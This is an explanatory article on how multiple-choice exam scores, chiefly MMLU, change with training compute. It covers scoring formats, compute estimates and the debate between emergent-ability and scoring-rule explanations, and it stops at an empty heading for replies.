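# How Exam Benchmark Scores Change with Training Compute

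## How a multiple-choice exam score and training compute are measured

A language model is a program that predicts text. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest phase of its training, it processes a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) slightly better. Developers compare models by giving them exams, most often multiple-choice ones because grading them requires no judgement. Scores depend heavily on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Models trained with little compute score no better than random guessing. With more compute, scores rise steeply and then flatten out below 100%, so a plot of score against compute is roughly S-shaped.

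Researchers broadly agree on this pattern but disagree about its cause. Some think that ability at exams appears only past a threshold of scale. Others attribute the jump to the scoring rule, the level of the training loss, or the trouble small models have with the answer format, regardless of what they have learned about the subject. Much of the disagreement depends on how an exam converts predictions into a score and how people count compute.

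### The MMLU exam

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the exam that the dispute mostly concerns. It covers 57 subjects in the humanities, the social sciences, science and mathematics, and other fields, including medicine, accounting and marketing. Some subjects come at several levels, such as high school, college and professional. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online material, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Every question has four options and one correct answer.

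Hendrycks and colleagues counted 15,908 questions. They set aside five per subject as worked examples and 1,540 for developers to tune their settings, and kept 14,079 for the test, with at least 100 in each subject. Later papers use a slightly smaller test set. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026), for example, lists 14,042 questions. Subjects have different numbers of questions, so averaging over questions may not give exactly the same score as averaging over subjects.

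Guessing on four-option questions gives an average score of 25%, called the chance level. A single run of guesses will vary around that average, with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points on the full exam of 14,042 questions (the square root of 0.25 × 0.75 / 14,042) and about 4.3 points on a subject with 100 questions. A guesser would therefore rarely score as high as 27% on the full exam, but a score of 30% on a 100-question subject is only weak evidence of doing better than chance.

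Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure what a model had learned in pretraining, so they gave the main model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-3, no further training for the exam. GPT-3 was a base model, meaning it had been pretrained but not tuned to follow instructions, so they could only set it a task by giving it text to continue. The text began with a line introducing multiple-choice questions and answers about the exam subject. Up to five solved questions followed, the same ones every time, and then the test question with its options and the word "Answer:". Researchers call this few-shot prompting.

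At the end of the prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The scorer compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D, and records the most likely of the four as the model's answer. If the model gives A 2%, B 5%, C 3% and D 1%, with the remaining 89% spread over all other tokens, the scorer records B. The model can't leave a question blank, and a correct answer earns the same mark whether the model favored it narrowly or was nearly certain. The model also can't write out any reasoning first, because its answer has to be the next token.

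Two MMLU scores are comparable only if they were produced with the same prompting method, because the method affects the result. The largest GPT-3 scored 43.9% with solved examples in its prompt and about 37.7% without them. As *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) points out, MMLU places few restrictions on prompting, and some published scores come from models that were allowed to write out their reasoning before answering.

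### Lettered and cloze formats

One difference in procedure matters enough to have its own vocabulary. MMLU's original form is the lettered format: the model sees the four options, each with its letter, and must produce a letter. In the cloze format the model sees the question alone, and the scorer checks how probable the text of each option would be as a continuation. An invented question looks like this in each:

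| | Lettered format | Cloze format |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model receives | Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere? A. oxygen B. nitrogen C. carbon dioxide D. argon. Answer: | Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere? Answer: |
| Continuations the scorer compares | A, B, C, D | oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, argon |
| Correct if the most probable is | B | nitrogen |

The cloze format is closer to what pretraining teaches, which is to continue a text with plausible words. The lettered format also requires the model to connect a fact to an arbitrary symbol and then produce that symbol. According to *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing language models (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), the cloze format was introduced in the evaluation of GPT-3 on other exams. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, describes comparing the likelihood of each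 possible completion.

Cloze scoring tends to penalize long options, because the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The usual remedy is to divide the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens or characters, but this can also produce errors. Suppose the correct answer is "nitrogen" and a model gives it a probability of 0.08. The model gives "carbon" a probability of 0.05 and then "dioxide" 0.95, because the second word is easy to guess after the first. Nitrogen has the higher raw probability, 0.08 against 0.0475 for carbon dioxide. But if each word is one token, the logarithm per token is −2.53 for nitrogen and −1.52 for carbon dioxide, so the wrong answer scores higher. Gu and colleagues also list a scheme that corrects for common words by dividing the probability of an answer by the probability that the model gives it after the bare word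 "Answer:", without any question. For MMLU, they recommend dividing by the number of characters.

Some questions cannot be converted to the cloze format. The model cannot judge the option "none of the above" without seeing the other options, and many questions that begin "Which of the following" have the same problem. Developers still often use the cloze format for small models and for checkpoints early in training. For example, *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) reports cloze scores for English MMLU because earlier work had found them a more reliable indicator at that stage. The two formats can give the same model very different scores, and one of the explanations for the flat stretch depends on this difference.

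The names for these formats vary from paper to paper. Lee and colleagues call the lettered format "symbol-based", and Gu and colleagues call it the "multiple-choice formulation". *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* uses "cloze" for a prompt that lists the options, which is nearly the opposite of its usual meaning.

### Counting training compute

Few developers publish a measured count of the operations that a training run took, but a good estimate needs only two numbers, the parameters N and the training tokens D:

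C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the factor of six, the approximate number of FLOPs that training takes per parameter per token. In the forward pass, which makes a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how the error would change if each parameter changed, takes roughly twice as many, bringing the total to about six.

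GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

A machine performing 10^15 operations per second would need about ten years to do that many. The GPT-3 paper's table lists 3.14 × 10^23 because it uses a more exact parameter count of 174.6 billion.

The formula's largest omission inside the model is part of the compute for attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the earlier ones. In the notation of Kaplan and colleagues, this part adds a fraction of about n/(12d) to the compute for the forward pass, where n is the length of text that the model handles at once and d is the model's width. The fraction is 1.4% for GPT-3, with n = 2,048 and d = 12,288, but could reach 22% for the smallest model in the same family, with a width of 768, so the formula is least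 accurate for small models.

Published totals may also include work that the formula ignores. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which describes DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, counts the work of recomputing intermediate results to save memory, which adds 33%. This helps explain why figures for the same model can differ. Gopher's training compute is 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula and 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022).

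Compute estimates for recent models need two adjustments. First, many of these models are mixtures of experts, which route each token through only part of the network. *ÜberWeb* (2026) counts only the parameters active for each token. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion at a time, so training it on 17 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all its parameters would give a figure about thirty times as large. Second, pretraining is now often followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores. For this stage, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses 10 operations per parameter for each generated token instead of the 6 used for pretraining, or 8 if the method doesn't need a second reference model. Compute figures for older base models do not include reinforcement learning.

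### Why the axis is logarithmic

The eight GPT-3 models were all trained on 300 billion tokens, with training compute ranging from 2.25 × 10^20 to 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, a factor of about 1,400. A logarithmic axis, on which each step to the right multiplies compute by ten (one order of magnitude), spreads these models out. On a linear axis one metre long, with the largest model at the far end, the 13-billion-parameter model would be 7 centimetres from the origin and the smallest less than a millimetre from it, so most of the models would be too close together to show a trend.

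The logarithmic axis also suits how models improve, because multiplying compute by a fixed factor comes much closer to producing equal gains than adding a fixed amount does. An extra 10^22 FLOP would nearly double the training compute of the 6.7-billion-parameter model but add only 3% to GPT-3's. The axis also makes measurement errors less visible. The 33% overhead in Gopher's count shifts a point by 0.12 orders of magnitude, which is hardly noticeable on a plot that spans four or five.

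The compute axis does not show how a developer divided the compute between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase for a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its training tokens, for about the same compute. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher. Two models trained with almost the same compute can therefore differ in score by more than some successive generations do. To correct for this, Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) plots each model at the compute that a model with a good balance of size and training text would have needed to predict text equally well.

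### Loss falls smoothly

The pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. At each position, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, and a probability of 1 gives 0. The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over many tokens, and lower is better.

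Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls with training compute along a power law. If the developer divides the compute well between model size and training data, the loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the compute. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, an 11% reduction. The relation is a straight line on a log-log plot. Kaplan and colleagues reported that it held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* extended the trend by two more with only slight deviation.

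A pure power law would eventually carry the loss to zero, which cannot happen, because no reader, human or machine, can be certain of every next word. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore wrote the loss as a floor plus two shrinking terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E represents the unpredictability of language itself, the second term the penalty for a finite model, and the third the penalty for finite training. The line is straight only after subtracting E, and its slope can differ between settings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the power law as a local empirical model and does not claim that it holds universally.

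None of these laws covers exam scores. Kaplan and colleagues fitted only loss, and Hoffmann and colleagues reported Chinchilla's MMLU score, but their equations do not cover it. Early MMLU results show why a model's exam score is not obvious from its loss. The full GPT-3 used 13.6 times as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter version, which implies a loss about 12% lower under the exponent of Kaplan and colleagues. Its MMLU score was 43.9%, compared with 26.0% for the 13-billion-parameter version. The two still smaller versions that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored 25.9% and 24.9%, so a substantial reduction in loss among the smaller models had not visibly raised the score.

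### A formula for the S-shaped curve

When researchers do fit a curve to exam scores, they usually choose a sigmoid, an S-shaped function. Written for accuracy A against compute C, it is

A(C) = r + (m − r) / (1 + exp(−k(log10 C − c0)))

Here r is the floor, which is 0.25 on a four-option exam, and m is the ceiling that scores approach. The midpoint c0 is the power of ten at which the score has covered half the distance from floor to ceiling, and k sets how steep the climb is. Take an invented model family with r = 0.25, m = 0.95, k = 1.5 and c0 = 24:

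| Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|
| 10^20 | 25.2% |
| 10^21 | 25.8% |
| 10^22 | 28.3% |
| 10^23 | 37.8% |
| 10^24 | 60.0% |
| 10^25 | 82.2% |
| 10^26 | 91.7% |

In the row for 10^23, the exponent is −1.5 × (23 − 24) = 1.5 and exp(1.5) is 4.48, so the formula adds 0.70 / (1 + 4.48) = 0.128 to the floor. The first tenfold increase in the table adds about half a percentage point to the score, while the tenfold increases just before and just after the midpoint add 22 points each.

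Psychologists used this type of curve for human examinees long before *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to language models. In its simplest version, a test-taker has an ability, a question has a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer is a sigmoid function of the difference between the two. Truong and colleagues evaluated 6,612 checkpoints (saved states of models) on questions from ten benchmarks and found that ability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. The chance of answering each question correctly therefore follows its own S-shaped curve as compute grows, with the curves for harder questions further to the right, and the exam score is the average of these curves. That average is not exactly a sigmoid, so the formula above is best treated as a convenient description. The formula also adds a floor, r, to allow for guessing.

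The left end of the curve deserves a closer look. Far below the midpoint the formula simplifies, and the part of the score above chance is close to

(m − r) × exp(−k × c0) × C^(k/2.303)

which is itself a power law. In the invented family it grows more than fourfold with each tenfold increase in compute, from 0.17 points at 10^20 to 0.77 at 10^21 and 3.3 at 10^22. The first of these is smaller than the standard error on the whole of MMLU, and on a subject with 100 questions even the third would be lost in the noise. A curve that rises everywhere can look perfectly flat in the data.

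In the simplified expression, the ceiling and the midpoint also appear only as a product. A second family with a ceiling of 60% and a midpoint at 23.54 would score 25.8% at 10^21 and 28.2% at 10^22, almost the same as the first family, which scores 28.3% at 10^22. Testing only the small models would therefore not distinguish the two families, even though the second would score 56% at 10^25 and the first 82%.

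This calculation holds only if real scores follow the formula even at low training compute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) classed MMLU among the abilities that are absent in small models and present in large ones. If that is right, small models would have shown no sign of the later rise. Why are scores flat at low compute, and could anyone have predicted the rise from them?

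## The case that exam ability appears past a compute threshold

Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the scores of small models. They surveyed published results for families of language models, each trained at several sizes, looking for tasks that every small model failed and some large model could do.

### What counts as emergent

The general idea comes from the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in his 1972 essay "More Is Different" that adding more of the same thing to a system can change the kind of behavior it shows. Wei and colleagues call a language model's ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they compare the change to a phase transition, such as the freezing of water. On a few-shot prompted task, this means that accuracy stays at chance up to some scale and is well above chance beyond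 it.

They treated unpredictability as a consequence of this definition. If every small model scores at chance, extrapolating from their scores predicts chance at any scale. Pretraining loss avoids this problem because it falls steadily. They also meant unpredictability in a looser sense, that developers don't deliberately build these tasks into pretraining, so nobody has a full list of what a model can be prompted to do.

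The first argument rules out only forecasts made by extending the accuracy curve. Someone who had measured something else in the small models, or had seen scores on similar tasks rise sharply, might still have had grounds for a forecast.

Wei and colleagues had one good example of a forecast that went wrong. Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, scored no better than chance on it when shown one solved example. OpenAI's researchers suspected GPT-3's architecture or training objective, and suggested trying a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. But more compute was enough, because Google's PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3, scored above chance once Google scaled it to 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

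### The MMLU evidence

Wei and colleagues reported that GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing on average when tested few-shot on MMLU, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did far better. They found this striking because it could mean that models unable to look up information while answering must pass some such compute threshold before they can answer knowledge questions across many subjects.

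The table lists their compute figures with each model's score. GPT-3's score comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, Gopher's from *Scaling Language Models*, and the large Chinchilla's from Hoffmann and colleagues. The small Chinchilla's score is an approximate value from Wei and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.7 billion | 4.77 × 10^21 | 25.9% |
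| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 1.20 × 10^22 | 24.9% |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.31 × 10^22 | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.14 × 10^23 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 417 million | 7.51 × 10^20 | 25.7% |
| Gopher | 1.4 billion | 2.52 × 10^21 | 27.3% |
| Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.28 × 10^22 | 29.5% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 5.46 × 10^23 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 8.47 × 10^21 | around 25% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.63 × 10^23 | 67.5% |

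No model in this table used between 2.31 × 10^22 and 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, and most of the climb in scores happened across that gap. The gaps within a single family are as wide or wider. The largest GPT-3 took about 14 times as much compute as the next size down, the largest Gopher 43 times and the large Chinchilla 66 times. Wei and colleagues list MMLU as emerging at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, but that is the training compute of the smallest model tested that did well. The threshold, if there is one, could be anywhere in the preceding order of magnitude.

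With gaps in compute this wide, a smooth climb looks like a jump. The invented model family from the previous section follows a sigmoid and has no threshold. At the compute of the four Gopher models, it would score 25.6%, 26.4%, 28.9% and 53.2%. The Gopher models scored 25.7%, 27.3%, 29.5% and 60.0%.

The Gopher scores also don't quite fit the description "no better than guessing". The 7.1-billion-parameter model scored 4.5 points above chance, about ten times the standard error of a score from guessing on the whole exam, and the three small models improved in order of size. Wei and Tay (2022) wrote in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, a blog post about the survey, that no model improved smoothly on the tasks they showed, which included MMLU. That is a fair description of GPT-3 but too strong for Gopher.

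The scores of the three smaller Gopher models suggested that a large rise was coming, but they did not give a usable forecast of its size. A rough forecast assumes that the part of the score above chance grows as a power of compute, as it does at the left end of a sigmoid. Extending the line through the second and third models gives about 46% for the largest model, while starting from the first model instead gives about 78%. The actual score was 60%. The same method gives no forecast for GPT-3, because its small models show no trend to extend.

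### The loss on six BIG-Bench tasks

Wei and colleagues also checked whether the models were improving in ways that accuracy didn't measure. They took six tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models, on which Google's LaMDA models had shown the emergent pattern. Three of the tasks require the model to write out an answer. These are arithmetic, unscrambling words, and transliterating from the phonetic alphabet. The other three are multiple choice. For each task they compared the usual score with the cross-entropy loss, the penalty used in pretraining, here applied to the correct answer.

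On all six tasks, the loss fell even where the score was at chance, which meant the small models were improving in a way the score did not capture. LaMDA models with up to 27 billion parameters, trained with up to about 10^22 FLOP, got almost every written answer wrong, but the larger of them gave the right answer a higher probability than the smaller ones did. On the three written tasks, the loss also began to fall faster at about the scale where the error rate began to drop, so changing the measure did not remove the threshold entirely.

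For the multiple-choice tasks they looked separately at the right and the wrong options. The penalty, minus the log-probability, fell for both at the same time. That seems impossible, since the probabilities of the options must add up to 1 and one cannot rise unless another falls. The explanation is that larger models give fewer extreme probabilities. Take an invented model that knows nothing about a set of two-option questions but always gives one option 99% and the other 1%. Half the time it backs the right one. Its average penalty on the right option is

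(−ln 0.99 − ln 0.01) / 2 = 2.31

and it is the same on the wrong option. A second model knows just as little but splits its bets 60 to 40. Its average penalty is 0.71 on each option. The loss has fallen by more than two thirds, and both models score 50%.

A falling loss on a multiple-choice task may mean only that a model has stopped being confidently wrong. A model that knows the answers gives the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones. Wei and colleagues found that in all three tasks, the log-probabilities of the right and wrong options diverged at a certain scale, where accuracy also rose substantially.

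*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* argues that loss does not make emergence predictable. Loss falls even in small models, but its decline does not show the scale at which models will begin to clearly favor the right option. The paper also argues that harsh scoring does not explain the whole effect, because the jump appears on classification tasks too, where there are no partly correct answers to mark down.

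The check has its limits. One of the three multiple-choice tasks had only 32 questions, and none of the six was MMLU.

### Their caveats

Wei and colleagues wrote that the scale at which an ability appears depends on the training data, among other things, and that they did not mean to claim that any particular scale was necessary. They gave PaLM as an example. Its 62-billion-parameter version, trained with 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, scored above chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not, although both had used more compute. Better data, with more code and more languages, may explain the difference, and so may changes to the architecture. Nobody had tested these explanations one at a time, because it would have cost too much.

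Hendrycks and colleagues had already reported a similar case when they introduced MMLU. They tested UnifiedQA, a family of models that other researchers had further trained on question-answering data. The version with 11 billion parameters scored 48.9%, five points above the largest GPT-3, and even a version with 60 million parameters scored about 29%. The number of parameters alone therefore doesn't explain why the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored only 26%.

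Wei and colleagues also plotted the MMLU scores of Gopher and Chinchilla against perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on WikiText103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. The plot looked much the same as the one against compute, because in these two families the models with more compute also had lower perplexity. They expected this correlation to weaken eventually, for example in models that retrieve documents and so predict text well with little training. They thought it was probably best to treat emergence as a function of many correlated variables.

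These caveats considerably weaken the idea of a compute threshold, though the definition still holds. If better data can move the threshold and perplexity can be used in place of compute, then the 10^23 FLOP figure is specific to the models of 2020 to 2022.

### The count of 137

In a later blog post, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, Wei tried to show that such abilities are common. He counted 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 51 MMLU subjects, seven tasks from other papers and 12 prompting strategies that help only large models.

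Wei credits all 51 subjects to Chinchilla models, seven to the 7-billion-parameter model and 44 to the 70-billion-parameter model. The list leaves out only six of the exam's 57 subjects. This count depends on some strong assumptions.

Listing 51 MMLU subjects as separate entries assumes that each subject is a separate ability. Wei and colleagues had listed the MMLU average as a single entry for GPT-3. If scores in the subjects rise together because of something they share, such as the lettered answer format, the 51 entries record a single change.

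The count also depends on where the line is drawn between chance and ability. For the 2022 survey, two authors classified the BIG-Bench tasks by hand and acknowledged that "near-random" is a subjective label. The line is harder to draw on MMLU because each subject has few questions. Wei lists Formal Logic because the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla scored 33.3% on it, only about two standard errors above the average from guessing. He lists High School Statistics as an ability that first appears in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla. The four Gopher models, from smallest to largest, scored 38.4%, 25.5%, 47.2% and 50.0% on that subject, and it is hard to say where in that series the ability appeared.

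Finally, an entry under the 70-billion-parameter model means only that scores on the subject rose sharply somewhere in a 66-fold range of compute. The 137 entries are better read as a list of curves in the literature of the time that were flat and then rose than as a count of thresholds.

### What later work has kept

*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) describes this definition as the first one specific to language models and the one most used in the literature. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still introduces emergent abilities with it, but immediately adds the objection that the choice of metric creates the jump. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the definition describes the shape of a graph and ignores what happens inside the model. It also makes emergence depend on which models people happen to have trained. If developers had only ever built large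 models, nobody would know that small ones fail, and no ability would count as emergent.

Researchers have been less willing to keep the idea of a compute threshold. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) places the critical point in the pretraining loss, an idea close to Wei and colleagues' perplexity plot. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) find that abilities still appear abruptly but that the timing depends partly on chance. They used Pythia models with checkpoints saved throughout training, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten versions of each size that differed only in their random starting values. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. At the smaller sizes, some of the ten versions never learned it. At the two largest sizes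 all ten did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the right token stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next as the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to.

This result comes from tiny models tested on single prompts. On a 57-subject exam, thousands of separate jumps could average out into a smooth curve. Still, the result means that a threshold would be a scale at which success becomes likely, though models below it could succeed and models above it could fail. The MMLU plots cannot show this because Hoffmann and colleagues trained the large Chinchilla only once, due to the cost, and a single run cannot show how much luck was involved.

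The claim that exam ability appears unpredictably has held up worst, at least for models that already score above chance. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model checkpoints to estimate the best score attainable at each level of pretraining compute on six benchmarks. They fitted S-shaped curves to earlier generations of models and tested them on later ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models that fell under the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended share. On mathematical reasoning, the attainable scores kept rising over time at the same compute. Zhang and colleagues had many models on the steep part of the curve, whereas a forecaster in 2021 with only the small GPT-3 models had none.

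## The case that the jump comes from the scoring rule

Wei and colleagues had shown that a model's loss on a task can improve while its accuracy stays at chance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) went further in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing from similar evidence that language models improve smoothly and predictably as they grow, and that the jump appears when researchers score the models' outputs with an all-or-nothing rule. Small test sets add to the effect because a very low accuracy on them looks like no ability at all.

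### From a smooth loss to a jump in exact answers

The derivation begins with a model's loss per token on the correct answers to some task. Schaeffer and colleagues let this loss fall as a power of the number of parameters N:

L(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c is a constant and α is negative. They chose this form for illustration, and any smooth decline would do. The probability that the model gives the correct token is then

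p(N) = exp(−L(N))

and it rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that a researcher scores the task by exact match, which gives a mark only if every token of the answer is right. If the model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others, it earns the mark on an answer of K tokens with probability

Accuracy(N) = p(N)^K

For an answer of five tokens, the numbers are:

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Exact-match accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens |
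|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% | 0.05 |

Between the second row and the fourth, the probability of getting each token right less than doubles, but accuracy rises nineteenfold. The average number of wrong tokens, 5 × (1 − p), falls linearly as p rises, so counting wrong tokens would show steady progress in the same models. The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares this to an athlete in training. The height she can jump increases gradually, but her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle quickly goes from almost nothing to near certainty.

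The first row shows why test size matters. A model with an accuracy of 0.03% gets about one answer in 3,000 right, so it will almost always score zero on a test of 100 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues add a third factor: most plots include few large models. The function p^5 is continuous, and it appears to jump only when its low values are too small to measure and few points fall on its steep part.

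The argument assumes that tokens are independent and that the loss on the task's own answers falls smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption is false, but find that the approximation still resembles the published curves. The smooth decline of pretraining loss doesn't guarantee the second, because that loss is an average over all kinds of text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, points out that a model could learn many separate skills abruptly, at different times, and still show a smooth average.

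The two losses should also be kept separate because they fall at different speeds. With the exponent of −0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found for ordinary text, raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.9 would take about sixteen orders of magnitude more compute. The loss on arithmetic answers must therefore fall much faster than the loss on ordinary text, and only measurements on the task itself can show whether it falls smoothly.

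### Multiple-choice questions

Exams such as MMLU need a separate argument, because in the lettered format the answer is a single token and the fifth power in the table does not apply. Wei and colleagues had already raised a version of this objection, noting that jumps also occur on classification tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that multiple-choice marking is discontinuous, because the mark goes from 0 to 1 when the correct option becomes the most probable.

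Four models of increasing size might give the right answer to a two-option question probabilities of 40%, 49%, 51% and 60%. Marked on their most probable option, they score 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their Brier scores, here the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right option, are 0.36, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.16. Only the Brier score reflects how similar the two middle models are. With four options, the right one only has to be more probable than each wrong one, so 30% earns the full mark if the most probable wrong option has 29%.

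This accounts for a jump on one question, but an MMLU score averages about 14,000 of them. Each question flips at its own level of compute, and the exam score is the share of questions on which the right option is ahead. Suppose a small model gets a quarter of the questions right by luck, and the remaining 10,500 flip at points spread evenly over six orders of magnitude. The score then climbs by 12.5 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute, with no flat stretch. For the score to stay within one point of chance over the first two orders of magnitude, a net total of at most 140 questions can flip from wrong to right, compared with 3,500 under an even spread. The marking rule does not explain why so few questions would flip early.

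The scoring rule is a weak explanation for scores that stay near chance, because a guessing model is close to choosing the right answer on many questions at once. If a model gives each of four options a random log-probability, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and adds no bonus to the right one, it scores 25%. A bonus of 0.02 gives 25.5%, which would be hard to tell from guessing. A bonus of 0.1 gives 27.6%, about seven standard errors above chance on the whole of MMLU. Near chance, then, the score rises in proportion to what the model knows. On these assumptions, the 26.0% scored by the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 corresponds to a bonus of about 0.04, so its score was low because it barely favored the right options.

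The scoring rule can hide a lot of progress if the model has the same bias on every question. Suppose that a model taking a four-option exam has a habit of answering A, worth 3 units of log-probability, and no other preferences. When the right answer is B, it gives A a probability of 87% and B about 4%. If training then adds 2 units to every right option, B rises to 25%, but A still has 68%, so the model keeps answering A and scores about 25% on the exam. Once training has added more than 3 units, the model switches to the right answer on all the questions it was getting wrong.

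*From Approximation to Emergence* gives the general form of this argument, in which a hidden score changes smoothly but the test records only whether it has passed a threshold. The average jumps only if most questions pass the threshold at about the same scale. In the invented case, the scoring rule hides the progress, but the habit of answering A makes the questions flip together. A flat MMLU average therefore needs another cause besides the scoring rule, and trouble with the lettered format is an obvious candidate.

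### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on arithmetic, on BIG-Bench and on image models. None of these tests re-scored MMLU.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested arithmetic on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They showed each model two solved examples and asked it to multiply two two-digit numbers or add two four-digit numbers. Under exact match, the scores jumped when the answer had four or five digits. They then re-scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. By this measure the models improved gradually with size. They also generated extra test questions, and with these every model scored above chance even on exact match. Accuracy fell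 roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula p^K predicts.

This is good evidence that the small models were not just failing. It is weaker evidence of smooth improvement, because there was no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. A sudden change in that 26-fold gap would look the same on the plot as a gradual one.

Schaeffer and colleagues used BIG-Bench to test whether jumps go with particular tasks or with particular scoring rules. At most five of the collection's 39 metrics produced any jumps, as measured by a numerical score for how sudden an improvement is. The researchers then examined the list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand. Jumps there appeared under only four metrics, and two of these, multiple-choice marking and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of them. That share would be more informative alongside the share of all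 BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics, since a metric used more often will collect more jumps.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were available through BIG-Bench. On tasks where LaMDA's scores jumped under multiple-choice marking, the jump disappeared under the Brier score. This is the closest of the paper's tests to an exam like MMLU, though it covers only one model family and a few tasks.

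Schaeffer and colleagues also warned that with about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, some curves will look like jumps by chance. They estimated about a million combinations. The product is actually 88,000, which is still large enough to support their point.

In the last test, they tried to produce jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks called autoencoders to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff, some cutoffs gave a curve that stayed near zero and then shot up. They also trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose smoothly, but a jump appeared when the network had to get several characters right in a row to earn the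 mark.

These experiments show that a scoring rule is enough to create a jump, but not that it created the published ones. Schaeffer and colleagues compared the handwriting result with GPT-3's curve on MMLU. The two look alike, but the comparison is loose because MMLU marks each question separately and never requires several right answers in a row. They wrote that they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some of the earlier claims appear to be mirages.

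### Replies from Wei and others

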